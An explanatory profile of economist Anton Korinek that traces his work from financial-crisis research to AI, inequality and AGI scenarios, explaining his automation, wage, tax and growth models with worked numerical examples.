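# Anton Korinek's path from the economics of AI and inequality to scenarios for near-term AGI

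## From financial crises to AI and inequality, before 2022

Anton Korinek is a macroeconomist at the University of Virginia who studies how artificial intelligence may change wages, inequality and growth. He grew up in Austria, earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007 and spent the first part of his career on financial crises and the regulation of capital flows between countries. Around 2015 he turned to AI. He now directs his university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, according to *Anton Korinek*, an interview by Sablik (2025) for the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine. He also sits on the economic advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic.

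His main co-author on AI in the early years was Joseph Stiglitz, the Columbia economist who won the Nobel prize in 2001 for work on imperfect information. Korinek called Stiglitz "the formative intellectual force behind my education as an economist" in *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, a public conversation from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group within Oxford University.

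Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. Some definitions go further, such as OpenAI's, which refers to most economically valuable work. Korinek points out that a lot of that work is physical, so a system that met this definition would need advanced robotics too. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not any single system counts as AGI. Economists who model automation usually break jobs down into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and ask which of them machines will take over. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Korinek puts it at roughly two-thirds, so a technology that made labour cheap would reduce most people's main source of income.

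### An idea from the crisis work

A pecuniary externality is a harm or benefit that one person's decision passes on to others through prices. Suppose a hundred investors each own a similar building and owe a bank most of its value. Rents fall, and one investor has to sell quickly, which slightly lowers the price of similar buildings. The other investors' collateral is now worth slightly less, so a few of them breach their loan terms and sell too. When deciding how much to borrow, each investor considered only the risk to their own building, so all hundred borrow more than they would if they could agree on a limit.

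Economists often dismiss price effects because a buyer gains what a seller loses. This is justified only if people could have insured themselves against the price change. If they could not, a regulator can in principle do better than the market.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explicitly extend this argument to technology. They describe the fall in wages that follows a worker-replacing invention as a pecuniary externality on workers, citing, among other work, a paper on financial frictions by Korinek and Eduardo Dávila. Like the borrower, the innovator doesn't account for how the decision affects the price of something other people have to sell. But a wave of forced sales leaves investors as a group poorer, while an invention normally makes the economy richer. The argument about technology is therefore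 mostly about sharing the gains, whereas the argument about debt was about reducing borrowing.

Korinek and Stiglitz ask what contracts people would sign if they did not yet know whether they would be workers or innovators. They argue that people would insure each other, so lucky innovators would pay workers whose wages fell. Real workers have no such insurance because they would have had to buy it before anyone had a clear idea of AI, and nobody can write a contract about an invention that does not exist yet. Entrepreneurs, the natural sellers of this insurance, also know far more about the technology than the buyers. On this view, taxing the winners to pay the losers does what a complete market would have done, and politicians who oppose it in the name of free markets have not considered what their ideal implies.

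### The turn of 2015

Korinek had programmed since his teens and had taken a course on neural networks at college. When such networks began to beat people at recognising images in the early 2010s, he started to take seriously the possibility that AGI would come sooner than most people expected, as he recalls in the Complexity Science Hub's *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*. He reasoned that if the brain is a very complicated neural network, and artificial networks could already do impressive things, it was natural to ask whether and when they would do everything else a brain does. The question became personal when his first child was born in 2015.

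He told Sablik that he had expected AI to become very powerful "within the next couple of decades", perhaps in his own lifetime and almost certainly in his daughter's. He was recalling this in September 2025, three years after a chatbot demonstration that he says shocked him, so hindsight may have sharpened the memory. He was less definite in what he published at the time. In 2017 he and Stiglitz quoted other people's dates for human-level AI without offering their own. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, the median estimate among AI experts was 2040 to 2050, and most of those experts gave 90% odds that it would arrive within the century. A couple of decades from 2015 is around 2035, somewhat earlier than the experts' median, although "very powerful" need not mean AGI.

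### More output, lower wages

The 2017 paper, which became a book chapter in 2019, holds the early position in its strongest form. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI will complement some jobs, but they think it more likely on the whole to substitute for labour. Their basic model takes the extreme case:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output Y comes from capital K and labour, which is the sum of human labour H and machine labour M. A unit of machine labour does the same work as a unit of human labour. The wage equals the value of what one more unit of labour adds to output.

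Adding a unit of machine labour raises output by that unit's own contribution. It also makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage of every existing unit falls and the return on capital rises. Under constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output), payments to labour and capital add up to exactly the total output, so capital gains exactly what existing labour loses.

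A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. If output equals the square root of the product of capital and total labour, capital and labour each earn half of output.

| | Capital | Human labour | Machine labour | Output | Wage | Human workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
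| Capital catches up | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.50 | 12.5% |

When the machines arrive, output doubles and wages halve. The income of the old capital's owners rises from 50 to 100 without their doing anything, while that of human workers falls from 50 to 25. A tax on half of the owners' gain would bring the workers back to 50 and still leave the owners with 75.

The last row shows the gentler long run that Korinek and Stiglitz also describe. If people can build more of everything, they invest until capital is no longer scarce, and the wage recovers. Workers' share of income falls towards zero as machines multiply, but their absolute pay need not fall. This no longer holds if something in the economy, such as land, cannot be reproduced. More and more machine labour then competes for the fixed resource, real wages fall permanently, and landowners collect the gains. Even then, Korinek and Stiglitz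 argue, a government could tax land heavily and give the money to workers without discouraging production, because the tax does not reduce the amount of land.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that technological progress can benefit everyone if redistribution wastes little output. If taxing the winners destroys too much output, workers may lose whatever the government does. They call Luddism a rational response for workers who lose and are not compensated. They also allow for a worse case, in which market failures cause an invention to leave everyone worse off. On one reading of the Great Depression, for example, better farming methods sharply lowered crop prices, ruined farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and city workers lost their rural customers. Where direct transfers are not possible, Korinek and Stiglitz turn to less precise tools, such as shorter patents, which lower prices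 sooner but may slow invention.

The argument depends largely on politics and on the assumption that machines are perfect substitutes for people, which builds in the conflict between them. Korinek and Stiglitz put politics outside the scope of the paper, even though they warn that rich innovators may use their money to resist redistribution. The model therefore shows that winners could pay, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

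It is doubtful that poor countries could compensate the people who lose from AI, since many of the winners live abroad and pay tax there. The 2017 paper has little on this, but Stiglitz explained the problem in the GovAI conversation. AI lowers the value of unskilled labour and of many natural resources, which are the main assets of many developing countries. East Asia grew rich by manufacturing for export, but that route is closing as factory employment declines worldwide. A government can tax its own billionaires, but there are very few ways to move money from the countries that gain to the ones that lose. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) adds that the new technologies tend to create winner-takes-all markets, which favours countries that are already rich.

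### Steering

A society might try to influence which inventions it gets, instead of compensating people afterwards. Korinek and Stiglitz call this steering technological progress, and they have been rewriting a paper about it since at least 2020. Their April 2020 draft, *Steering Technological Progress*, compares Google Maps with Waymo's self-driving cars. Google Maps lets someone who doesn't know a city work there as a driver, while a self-driving car replaces the driver. They also worry about technology that helps workers, because people who rely on an intelligent assistant may lose their skills and end up following its instructions like robots.

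In the theory behind this, a planner cannot move money between people and can only choose the technology. Firms left to themselves choose the technology that gives the most output, but the planner will give up some output to raise the pay of people to whom an extra dollar matters most. This leads to a formula for taxing or subsidising innovations, with subsidies for those that raise the earnings of the poor. The formula depends on how much an innovation changes the pay of each kind of labour or capital, who owns that labour or capital, and how badly the owners need the money compared with everybody else.

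In the August 2020 version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) find that a planner who wants higher wages should often make capital, rather than labour, more productive. This holds when the two are hard to substitute for each other, which they consider the more realistic case, because more productive capital makes labour relatively scarce and so raises wages. They also find that firms whose workers have bargaining power will choose technologies that make those workers easier to replace, even if this reduces efficiency somewhat.

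Korinek and Stiglitz's practical suggestions are more ordinary. Governments could lower taxes on labour and consider the effect on jobs when they fund AI research, and works councils could have a say in which technologies their companies install. They concede that the more fundamental an innovation is, the harder it is to predict whom it will help, so steering is least reliable for the inventions that matter most.

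In the May 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) report a second limit. As technology devalues labour, the case for steering at first gets stronger, because poorer workers need a raise more. Past a critical threshold it gets weaker, because labour contributes so little to production that changing the technology barely moves wages, and a government does better to redistribute income directly. This threshold does not appear in the abstract or introduction of either the August 2020 draft or the draft dated a year later (Korinek and Stiglitz 2021). Both drafts instead describe a future in which planners pay more attention to whether jobs are satisfying. In INET's plain-language article on the research, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek presents steering as a way to give society time to build institutions that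 do not depend on wages.

### AGI at the edge of the picture

Korinek's work dealt with AGI even before those later versions. The last part of the 2017 paper is a grim account of machines that surpass human intelligence. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a race between people and AI systems for scarce resources, on the model of Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population presses against the food supply. AI systems get better at producing things and cheaper to copy every year, while human biology hardly changes. At first people gain from the extra productivity, but later the machines bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people cannot afford them. The human population can then shrink without anyone starving, if more and more couples decide they cannot give children a decent life. As a remedy, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest either forbidding people to sell their share of land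 and energy to AI systems or paying them an income that rises with the price of such things. They acknowledge in a footnote that this works only if the machines respect property rights.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) also brought up AGI at the start of *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, their slides for a Washington conference in February 2018. The slides describe two opposing camps. The "techno-pessimists" see AI as another wave of automation, painful for some workers in the short run but nothing special in the long run. The "techno-optimists" expect AI to replace humans in thinking. As the slides summarise their view, "we are clearly not there yet", but AGI, once developed, would make human labour redundant and "change everything".

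The steering drafts are more reserved about human-level AI. All three versions from 2020 and 2021 call forecasts of its arrival within several decades "alarmist" and speculative, then use those forecasts as a reason to study the question. Yet *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020), the slides for a March 2020 talk on the same project, describes AI as threatening "most (all?) labor with redundancy". Korinek gave that talk, and the co-authors may not have agreed about how soon this would matter.

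Their GovAI conversation took place on 3 May 2021, according to OxTalks, Oxford's events listing. Korinek said that quite a few AI experts expected transformative AI within the next few decades and that it could make all human labour redundant. He then asked Stiglitz to suppose that it would arrive by 2100. Stiglitz was willing to imagine a "new serfdom" in which a few people control the technology, but he opposed a universal basic income for the next 30 or 40 years because he thought the move to clean energy would need all the available workers. Korinek asked whether faster progress in AI would change his mind, and Stiglitz said it would not, short of a miracle.

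By around the end of 2021, Korinek had written a survey with the economist Philip Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI. He had also released a free online course on the economics of AI, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund in the effective altruism movement. The six modules cover labour markets, steering and the possibility of a singularity in growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. According to GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course*, the course ends with the question of what economics can contribute to controlling highly intelligent algorithms.

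## What changed in 2022 and 2023, and the reasons he gives

Korinek first saw a modern chatbot in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later he told Sablik that he had been "quite blown away". He realised that powerful general-purpose systems would arrive "much sooner" than he had expected, and he began to think about how to spend the time left before machines could do better research than him.

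His recollections are not entirely consistent. In a podcast from the Center for AI Policy in late 2024, he also dated the change to 2022 but traced it to the first language models to become popular with the public, such as ChatGPT. In his 2024 interview with the Complexity Science Hub, he recalled that when he started his research on AI, the idea of machines surpassing people at complex thinking "seemed distant". A year later he remembered having expected very powerful AI within a couple of decades of 2015, which, if accurate, would make the shock of 2022 smaller.

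His first paper after the demonstration, *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (Korinek 2023), was more guarded. Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text, which can then write, code and answer questions. Writing in February, Korinek warned that it was equally easy and dangerous to overestimate or underestimate them. He gave no date for AGI, but he expected researchers to let the models draft more and more of their papers and eventually to "just rubber-stamp" the output. He thought human economists' work might one day become redundant, though he called this long-term outlook speculative. The paper shows that within five months of the demonstration he was treating language models as the start of something very large. Whether his expected date for AGI had moved can't be confirmed, because he had not published an earlier one.

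### General where earlier AI was narrow

The AI of 2015 was of no use to Korinek in his work because he is a theorist, though it could have helped an economist who analysed images. Each system of that period did one thing well, which left a difference in kind between machines and people. In his February 2023 paper, he argued that language models were starting to blur this difference because of how developers train them.

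A developer hides words in a huge body of text and trains a model to predict them. To do this well, the model has to learn grammar and something about the world. For example, it learns that "cats and dogs" refers to animals in a sentence about a woman who loves them, but to the weather in "it's raining cats and dogs." The developer can then adapt the same model into a chatbot or a coding assistant. Korinek compares the general training to a liberal arts degree and the adaptation to graduate school.

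This generality matters to an economist because, for the past two centuries, when a machine took over one task, workers moved on to tasks that machines could not do. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, his written statement to a US Senate forum on 1 November 2023, Korinek (2023) answered the objection that the economy has always created new jobs to replace the old ones. He argued that every new job recombines abilities people already have, so once machines have all those abilities, they will be as good as people at the new jobs too.

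That conclusion is true almost by definition, as he said in the Center for AI Policy podcast. The dispute is over whether machines will acquire all human abilities, including the physical ones, and do the work for less than a human wage. Korinek told the senators that some demand for human workers would probably remain, for instance in law-making, but he doubted it would be enough to keep wages at their current level. He also pointed out the irony that, after economists had spent decades advising people to get more education, the most educated workers were now the most exposed.

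### Computing power, and the brain as a yardstick

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. In February 2023 Korinek reported that the compute used to train the leading models had doubled every six months for a decade, a thousandfold increase every five years. Researchers had also found scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In the Senate statement he also counted better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute, and estimated that "effective" computing power was growing tenfold a year. The slides for his June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026), *Transformative AI*, give similar figures, with compute growing more than fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, which multiply to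 about ten.

Korinek expects computing power to matter more than cleverness. He borrows this idea from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that researchers who build human expertise into AI systems do better at first but eventually lose to those who simply add compute. Chess programmers spent years building human players' knowledge into their programs. Then DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without human input and could beat every other program within 24 hours. Korinek suspects that economists, who spend their careers fine-tuning models of human behaviour, will learn the same lesson.

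The smooth curve describes errors in predicting text, but useful abilities, such as arithmetic, can appear suddenly and surprise even the developers. Korinek told the Senate that the growth in compute was highly likely to continue for at least several more years, but that nobody knew what this would mean for capabilities. The trend is therefore a good reason to expect much better models, but it can't reliably predict the year in which AGI will arrive.

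The trend also has to end. In an April 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, Korinek said that the resources going into training the top systems had tripled every year for about 15 years. If a training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled ten more times, it would reach $59 trillion, roughly twice the annual output of the United States. He wondered whether AGI would come before developers ran out of money to keep scaling. If it didn't, progress could slow and AGI could take "quite a few years longer", although he did not think this was the more likely path.

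More compute leads to human-level AI only if human ability has a ceiling that machines can reach. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the IMF's magazine, Korinek (2023) contrasts two views on whether such a ceiling exists. On one view, the human brain can master tasks of unlimited complexity, so people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier work, which fits the experience of the past two centuries. On the other view, the brain is a biological computer, and thoughts, emotions, creativity and intuition all result from computation. Biology limits how much the brain can compute, so there must be a hardest task that people can do, and machines that keep improving will eventually be able to do it.

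Korinek then argued that machines were already catching up. By many measures, he wrote, the computational complexity of the leading models was close to that of the human brain, and machines can exchange information much faster than people can talk. He had also compared models with the brain in one sentence of the February paper, citing a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He told the Senate that it was perhaps "no coincidence" that AI had become widely useful at about this time.

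The argument that human ability has a ceiling is stronger than the claim that machines were close to it in 2023. How close they seem depends on what is counted. Korinek estimates that the large models of early 2023 had about 100 billion parameters, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Even a network as big as a brain would still have to learn the right things. Korinek found that the models he compared to the brain in February 2023 could not reliably solve an undergraduate economics problem.

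### Trying the models on his own work

For the February 2023 paper, Korinek tried 25 research tasks in six areas, mostly with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. He rated the model "highly useful" for a task if it worked as expected most of the time, "useful" if it saved time but needed careful checking, and "experimental" if its results were inconsistent.

| Area | Tasks | Highly useful | Useful | Experimental |
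|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Background research | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Data analysis | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The model was best at writing and worst at mathematics. In one test, Korinek described a consumer who divides income between two goods. The model set up the problem correctly, then got a derivative wrong, and most of what followed was gibberish. When he corrected the derivative, it finished the problem correctly. When he also corrected a minus sign and asked again, it produced gibberish again. In a coding test, it caught typing errors but missed a nonsensical number he had planted.

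Korinek found the model worth using for what he calls micro tasks, which are too small to hand to a research assistant. It regularly made basic logical mistakes with great confidence, and he would not employ a person who did that. But it answered instantly, so it saved him time even though he had to check its answers.

*Generative AI for economic research* appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in December 2023, and the journal requires Korinek to update it twice a year. In the October 2024 update, *Fall 2024 Update of Generative AI for Economic Research* (2024), he compared OpenAI's best models with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The newer models could take in 16 times as much text at once and wrote three times as fast, and their output cost 92% less. He considered better reasoning the most significant recent advance. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a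 problem in hidden steps before it answers.

Speaking to the Center for AI Policy at about the same time, Korinek said that the tools had made him 10 to 15% more productive a year earlier, and that the figure was now "probably at least 25%". Asked about 2025, he extrapolated to 35 or 40% but stressed that this was hard to predict. By September 2025 he was using reasoning models to derive and prove results in his economic models, the kind of work that earlier tools had done worst in 2023.

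The percentages are Korinek's impressions of his own work as an enthusiastic user, and he did not report timing himself with and without the tools. The progress in mathematics is better evidence, because a theorist can check whether a proof is right. These tests came after the demonstration, so they did not cause his change of mind, but they gave him reason to shift his views further in the same direction.

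### When AGI might arrive

Korinek often reports other people's forecasts alongside his own. In 2023 he most often cited that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that spring and expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years.

| Date | Source | Korinek's own view | Forecasts he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Korinek to the US Senate forum | At least 10% each for AGI within 5 years, AGI in 20 years, and AI as an ordinary technology | Hinton: 5 to 20 years |
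| December 2023 | Korinek in the IMF's magazine | More than 10% for each of three similar scenarios | Hinton: 5 to 20 years; some researchers are sceptical |
| 2024 | Complexity Science Hub | AGI "probable" within a decade and highly likely within 20 years; human-level AI possible within a couple of years | None |
| Late 2024 | Center for AI Policy | AI may catch up with people in "maybe five years, maybe 20" | None |
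| September 2025 | Sablik | The labs are "not too wrong" about timelines, though it may take a little longer | The head of a leading lab: fears of 20% unemployment within one to five years |
| April 2026 | Clearer Thinking | "Some sort of takeoff" quite likely in the next couple of years; much faster growth in perhaps three years, perhaps ten | None |
| June 2026 | Korinek at the Bank of England | AI "could soon" outperform people at all cognitive tasks | None |

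In 2023, Korinek gave each of three scenarios a probability of at least 10%. That leaves 70% unassigned, so the figures are compatible with almost any view of which scenario is most likely. He did label AGI in 20 years the "baseline", which hints that he leaned toward it.

The 2024 interview is much clearer. AGI within a decade means by about 2034, close to the date he remembers having in mind for very powerful AI in 2015. But his timeline had changed a great deal from what he had published. In drafts as late as 2021, he and Stiglitz called forecasts of human-level AI within several decades "alarmist".

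His 2025 remark about the labs suggests an earlier date. UVA Darden, his university's business school, quotes him as saying that a scenario in which AGI arrives in two to five years is "probably the closest" to the labs' predictions. If the labs are not too wrong, AGI would arrive around 2030 or somewhat later.

In 2026 Korinek talked less about AGI than about a takeoff, in which progress in AI feeds on itself and speeds up the whole economy. A takeoff depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. He had noticed an early sign of this in February 2023, when he wrote in a footnote that the labs' own models were making their programmers more productive. By April 2026 he thought the systems were "probably pretty close" to improving themselves. He told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that once AI research is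 fully automated, a growth explosion could follow "within as little as three years".

### Preparing for an economy with less work

After the demonstration, Korinek chose two lines of work. One was to stay at the cutting edge of using AI, which includes his tests. The other was the economics of advanced AI, above all how to share the gains widely.

The Senate statement shows how this changed his policy advice. Korinek argued that a large universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be a mistake for now because existing programmes target people in need and cost less. He instead proposed a "seed UBI", which would pay a token amount and grow automatically if AI began to replace most work, so that the system would be ready. In the Center for AI Policy podcast, he guessed that a new system would take a year or more to set up, and he recalled the chaos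 of Covid relief, when the US government sent cheques to people who had died. He also asked the senators for a commission of AI experts and economists, and for a plan within 12 months for reforming taxes and the safety net.

In his 2021 conversation with Korinek, Stiglitz had opposed a basic income because he thought the economy would need all its workers for decades. A basic income of a few dollars a month largely avoids this objection, since hardly anyone would stop working for so little.

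The question of who would pay for more government support led Korinek to write a paper on taxes with Lee Lockwood, who is also an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek told Sablik that taxes on labour income probably bring in more than two-thirds of government revenue. If AI makes labour cheap, governments will lose this revenue just when more people need help. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood work out what governments could tax instead.

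Korinek and Lockwood expect the change to come in two stages. At first AI displaces workers, and governments come to rely mainly on taxing consumption. Such a tax also reaches people who live off their capital, because they spend money too. Today a high consumption tax discourages work because it reduces what wages can buy. That matters less when few people earn wages, so governments would have more freedom to set different rates for different goods. In their plain-language summary, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. By this logic, a tax should apply to a personal chatbot subscription but not to the computers a drug company uses for research.

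Later, AGI systems might produce most of the output and use most of it to build more machines. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Suppose the machines are worth 100 and whatever remains after tax grows by 20% a year. A 15% tax raises 15 in the first year, and a 5% tax raises 5. Ten years later the lower tax raises slightly more, about 18.5 against 18.3, and the gap then keeps growing. The best rate therefore depends on how impatient people are. It also depends on whether people still have the power to tax the machines, which is a harder problem than choosing the rate.

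Korinek presented the tax paper in September 2025 at a workshop on transformative AI held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading network of American economists. He credits the NBER with making the subject respectable after years in which almost no economists took it seriously. The workshop papers became a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which he edited with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson. In August 2025 he had launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at his university. Its work includes workshops where researchers from every field consider how AI will affect their subject.

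He joined Anthropic in March 2026, on leave from the university. Anthropic says he leads work at its new Anthropic Institute on how transformative AI could reshape "the very nature of economic activity". By September he and his colleagues there had published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy up to 2030.

The job gives him a stake in the subject, because an AI developer benefits when people believe that powerful AI is near. When Anthropic announced the institute, it said that such AI was coming "far sooner than many think". Korinek's timeline had shortened well before he took the job, although he was already an unpaid member of the company's economic advisory council when he called the labs "not too wrong". His remarks quoted here about an imminent takeoff all appeared after he took the job. He may simply know more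 now, since the institute has access to information that only AI developers have. In his slides for the Bank of England, he states that the views are his own and not necessarily Anthropic's.

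## How his AGI scenarios work

Korinek describes several possible futures without forecasting which will happen, works out what each would do to output and wages, and asks governments to prepare for all of them. In his December 2023 article for the IMF's magazine, he compared this to holding a portfolio of investments and argued that it is unwise to plan for a single outcome when leading experts disagree so much.

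The article has three scenarios. Under business as usual, AI automates some cognitive work, and displaced workers move to jobs that are on average more productive. Growth continues at its familiar pace and wages keep rising. AI advances to AGI over 20 years in the "baseline" scenario and over five in the "aggressive" one. Output then grows much faster, because a shortage of workers no longer limits it. Wages rise at first, then plummet as AGI gets close.

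Korinek took some comfort from the fact that replacing scarce workers with cheap machines causes both the boom and the collapse in wages. The money to compensate workers should therefore exist, as he and Stiglitz had argued in 2017. He also expected regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages to cause delays, and thought society might choose to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers. He advised governments to track which scenario is coming true by watching AI's results on work tasks, investment in AI, its adoption by firms and, eventually, the productivity and labour statistics.

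### Tasks in order of difficulty

The wage and output paths come from a model he built with Donghyun Suh, also at the University of Virginia. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. These tasks never change, and new jobs only recombine them, as Korinek had told the Senate. A prompt engineer decides what output is needed, writes an instruction, reads the result and tries again, all of which people did before generative AI.

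Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, i, which they prefer to think of as the amount of computation a machine needs for the task. This often differs from how hard the task feels to a person. Adding up a spreadsheet takes a machine almost no computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Machines can do every task below a threshold I, which grows exponentially as computing improves:

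y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i < I

y(i) = ℓ(i) if i ≥ I

Here y(i) is how much of task i the economy performs, k(i) is the capital assigned to it and ℓ(i) is the labour. Below the threshold, a unit of capital and a unit of labour do the same work. Above it, only people can do the task. All the tasks together produce output Y:

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is overall productivity, and Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity up to i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, which makes tasks complements. For example, a restaurant with too few cooks gains little from extra waiters.

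While labour is scarce, firms use people only for the tasks that machines can't do. In the simulations σ is 0.5, and the equations for output and the wage w then reduce to:

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

w = Y²(1−Φ)² / (A L²)

K is total capital, L is total labour and Φ is now the share of tasks that machines can do. A hypothetical economy with 4 units of capital, 1 unit of labour and A equal to 1 shows what happens as Φ rises.

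| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Automation raises wages by putting plentiful capital to work on more tasks, which makes the economy richer and increases demand for the work that only people can do. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's contribution less valuable. The first effect is larger initially, but the second eventually outweighs it.

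Labour stops being scarce when machines can do 80% of tasks or, in general, when that share, Φ, reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, so some people do automated tasks alongside machines and earn what a unit of capital earns. Wages have then fully collapsed, even though a fifth of tasks still need a person. The collapse can also come with little warning. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and stronger complementarity, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

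### Why a ceiling matters

A higher return on capital encourages people to invest, so capital grows. If machines can do 80% of tasks in the hypothetical economy and capital grows from 4 to 9, output rises from 5 to 9 and the wage rises from 1 to 3.24, because labor is scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The race ends if machines can do every task. Output is then A(K + L), so another worker adds A, however much capital there is. In the example, automating the last fifth of tasks raises output from 9 to 10 and cuts the wage from 3.24 to 1. Korinek's view of the brain as a computer implies that there is a most complex task people can do. If so, a steadily rising threshold must eventually pass it, and wages then collapse however much people save.

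Without a ceiling, some tasks always remain for people, but wages may still collapse. What matters is how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks. With the parameter values in the simulations, there are three possibilities:

- If the share shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages grow in the long run, and faster automation makes them grow faster.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down because investment can't keep up.
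- Above 18%, automation wins the race and wages fall to A.

Korinek and Suh simulated the three scenarios from the IMF article and added a fourth, in which AI quickly automates a large part of the economy but leaves a long tail of tasks to people.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The human-only share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
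| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Rapid automation, then a long tail of human-only tasks | Grows more slowly once labour is scarce again | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

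The parameter values imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a floor of 0.5, so a collapse cuts the wage by almost two-thirds.

The shape of these paths is more informative than the numbers. Korinek and Suh took their dates for AGI from Geoffrey Hinton's guess of 5 to 20 years. The 18% growth rate follows from their choice of parameters. It is calculated by subtracting a rate of impatience (0.04) and a rate of depreciation (0.1) from A (0.5), then dividing the result by 2, which reflects how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8%.

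Wages also depend on what else the model includes. Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of income. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. If AI also automates research, A itself rises, and wages can grow quickly even after labour stops being scarce. They expect both forces to matter but did not combine them in one model, so they leave open which would be stronger.

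They also considered a government that deliberately slows automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would step in after about 14 years, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up nearly all the output it could have had. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek argues that policy must be able to adapt, because outcomes vary so much with how complex human tasks are and how fast AI improves, both of which are unknown.

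### An explosion, or a rounding error?

In 2026 Korinek co-wrote two papers whose results seem to conflict. One finds that using AI to do research could make growth explode, and the other finds that it would make little difference by 2030.

Korinek and Suh had already derived a simple condition for an explosion:

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and Φ is still the share of ordinary production tasks they can do. The lower θ is, the harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. Automating research produces more ideas, and automating production provides more capital for research, so both push the economy towards explosive growth.

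In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several research sectors at once, with discoveries in one helping the others. Better AI software speeds up research on software and chips, which in turn produces better AI. Higher output also pays for more research. If these loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the economy heads for a singularity, where output becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if the first doubling of output took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Real output can't become infinite, so a singularity marks the point at which the model stops describing a possible economy.

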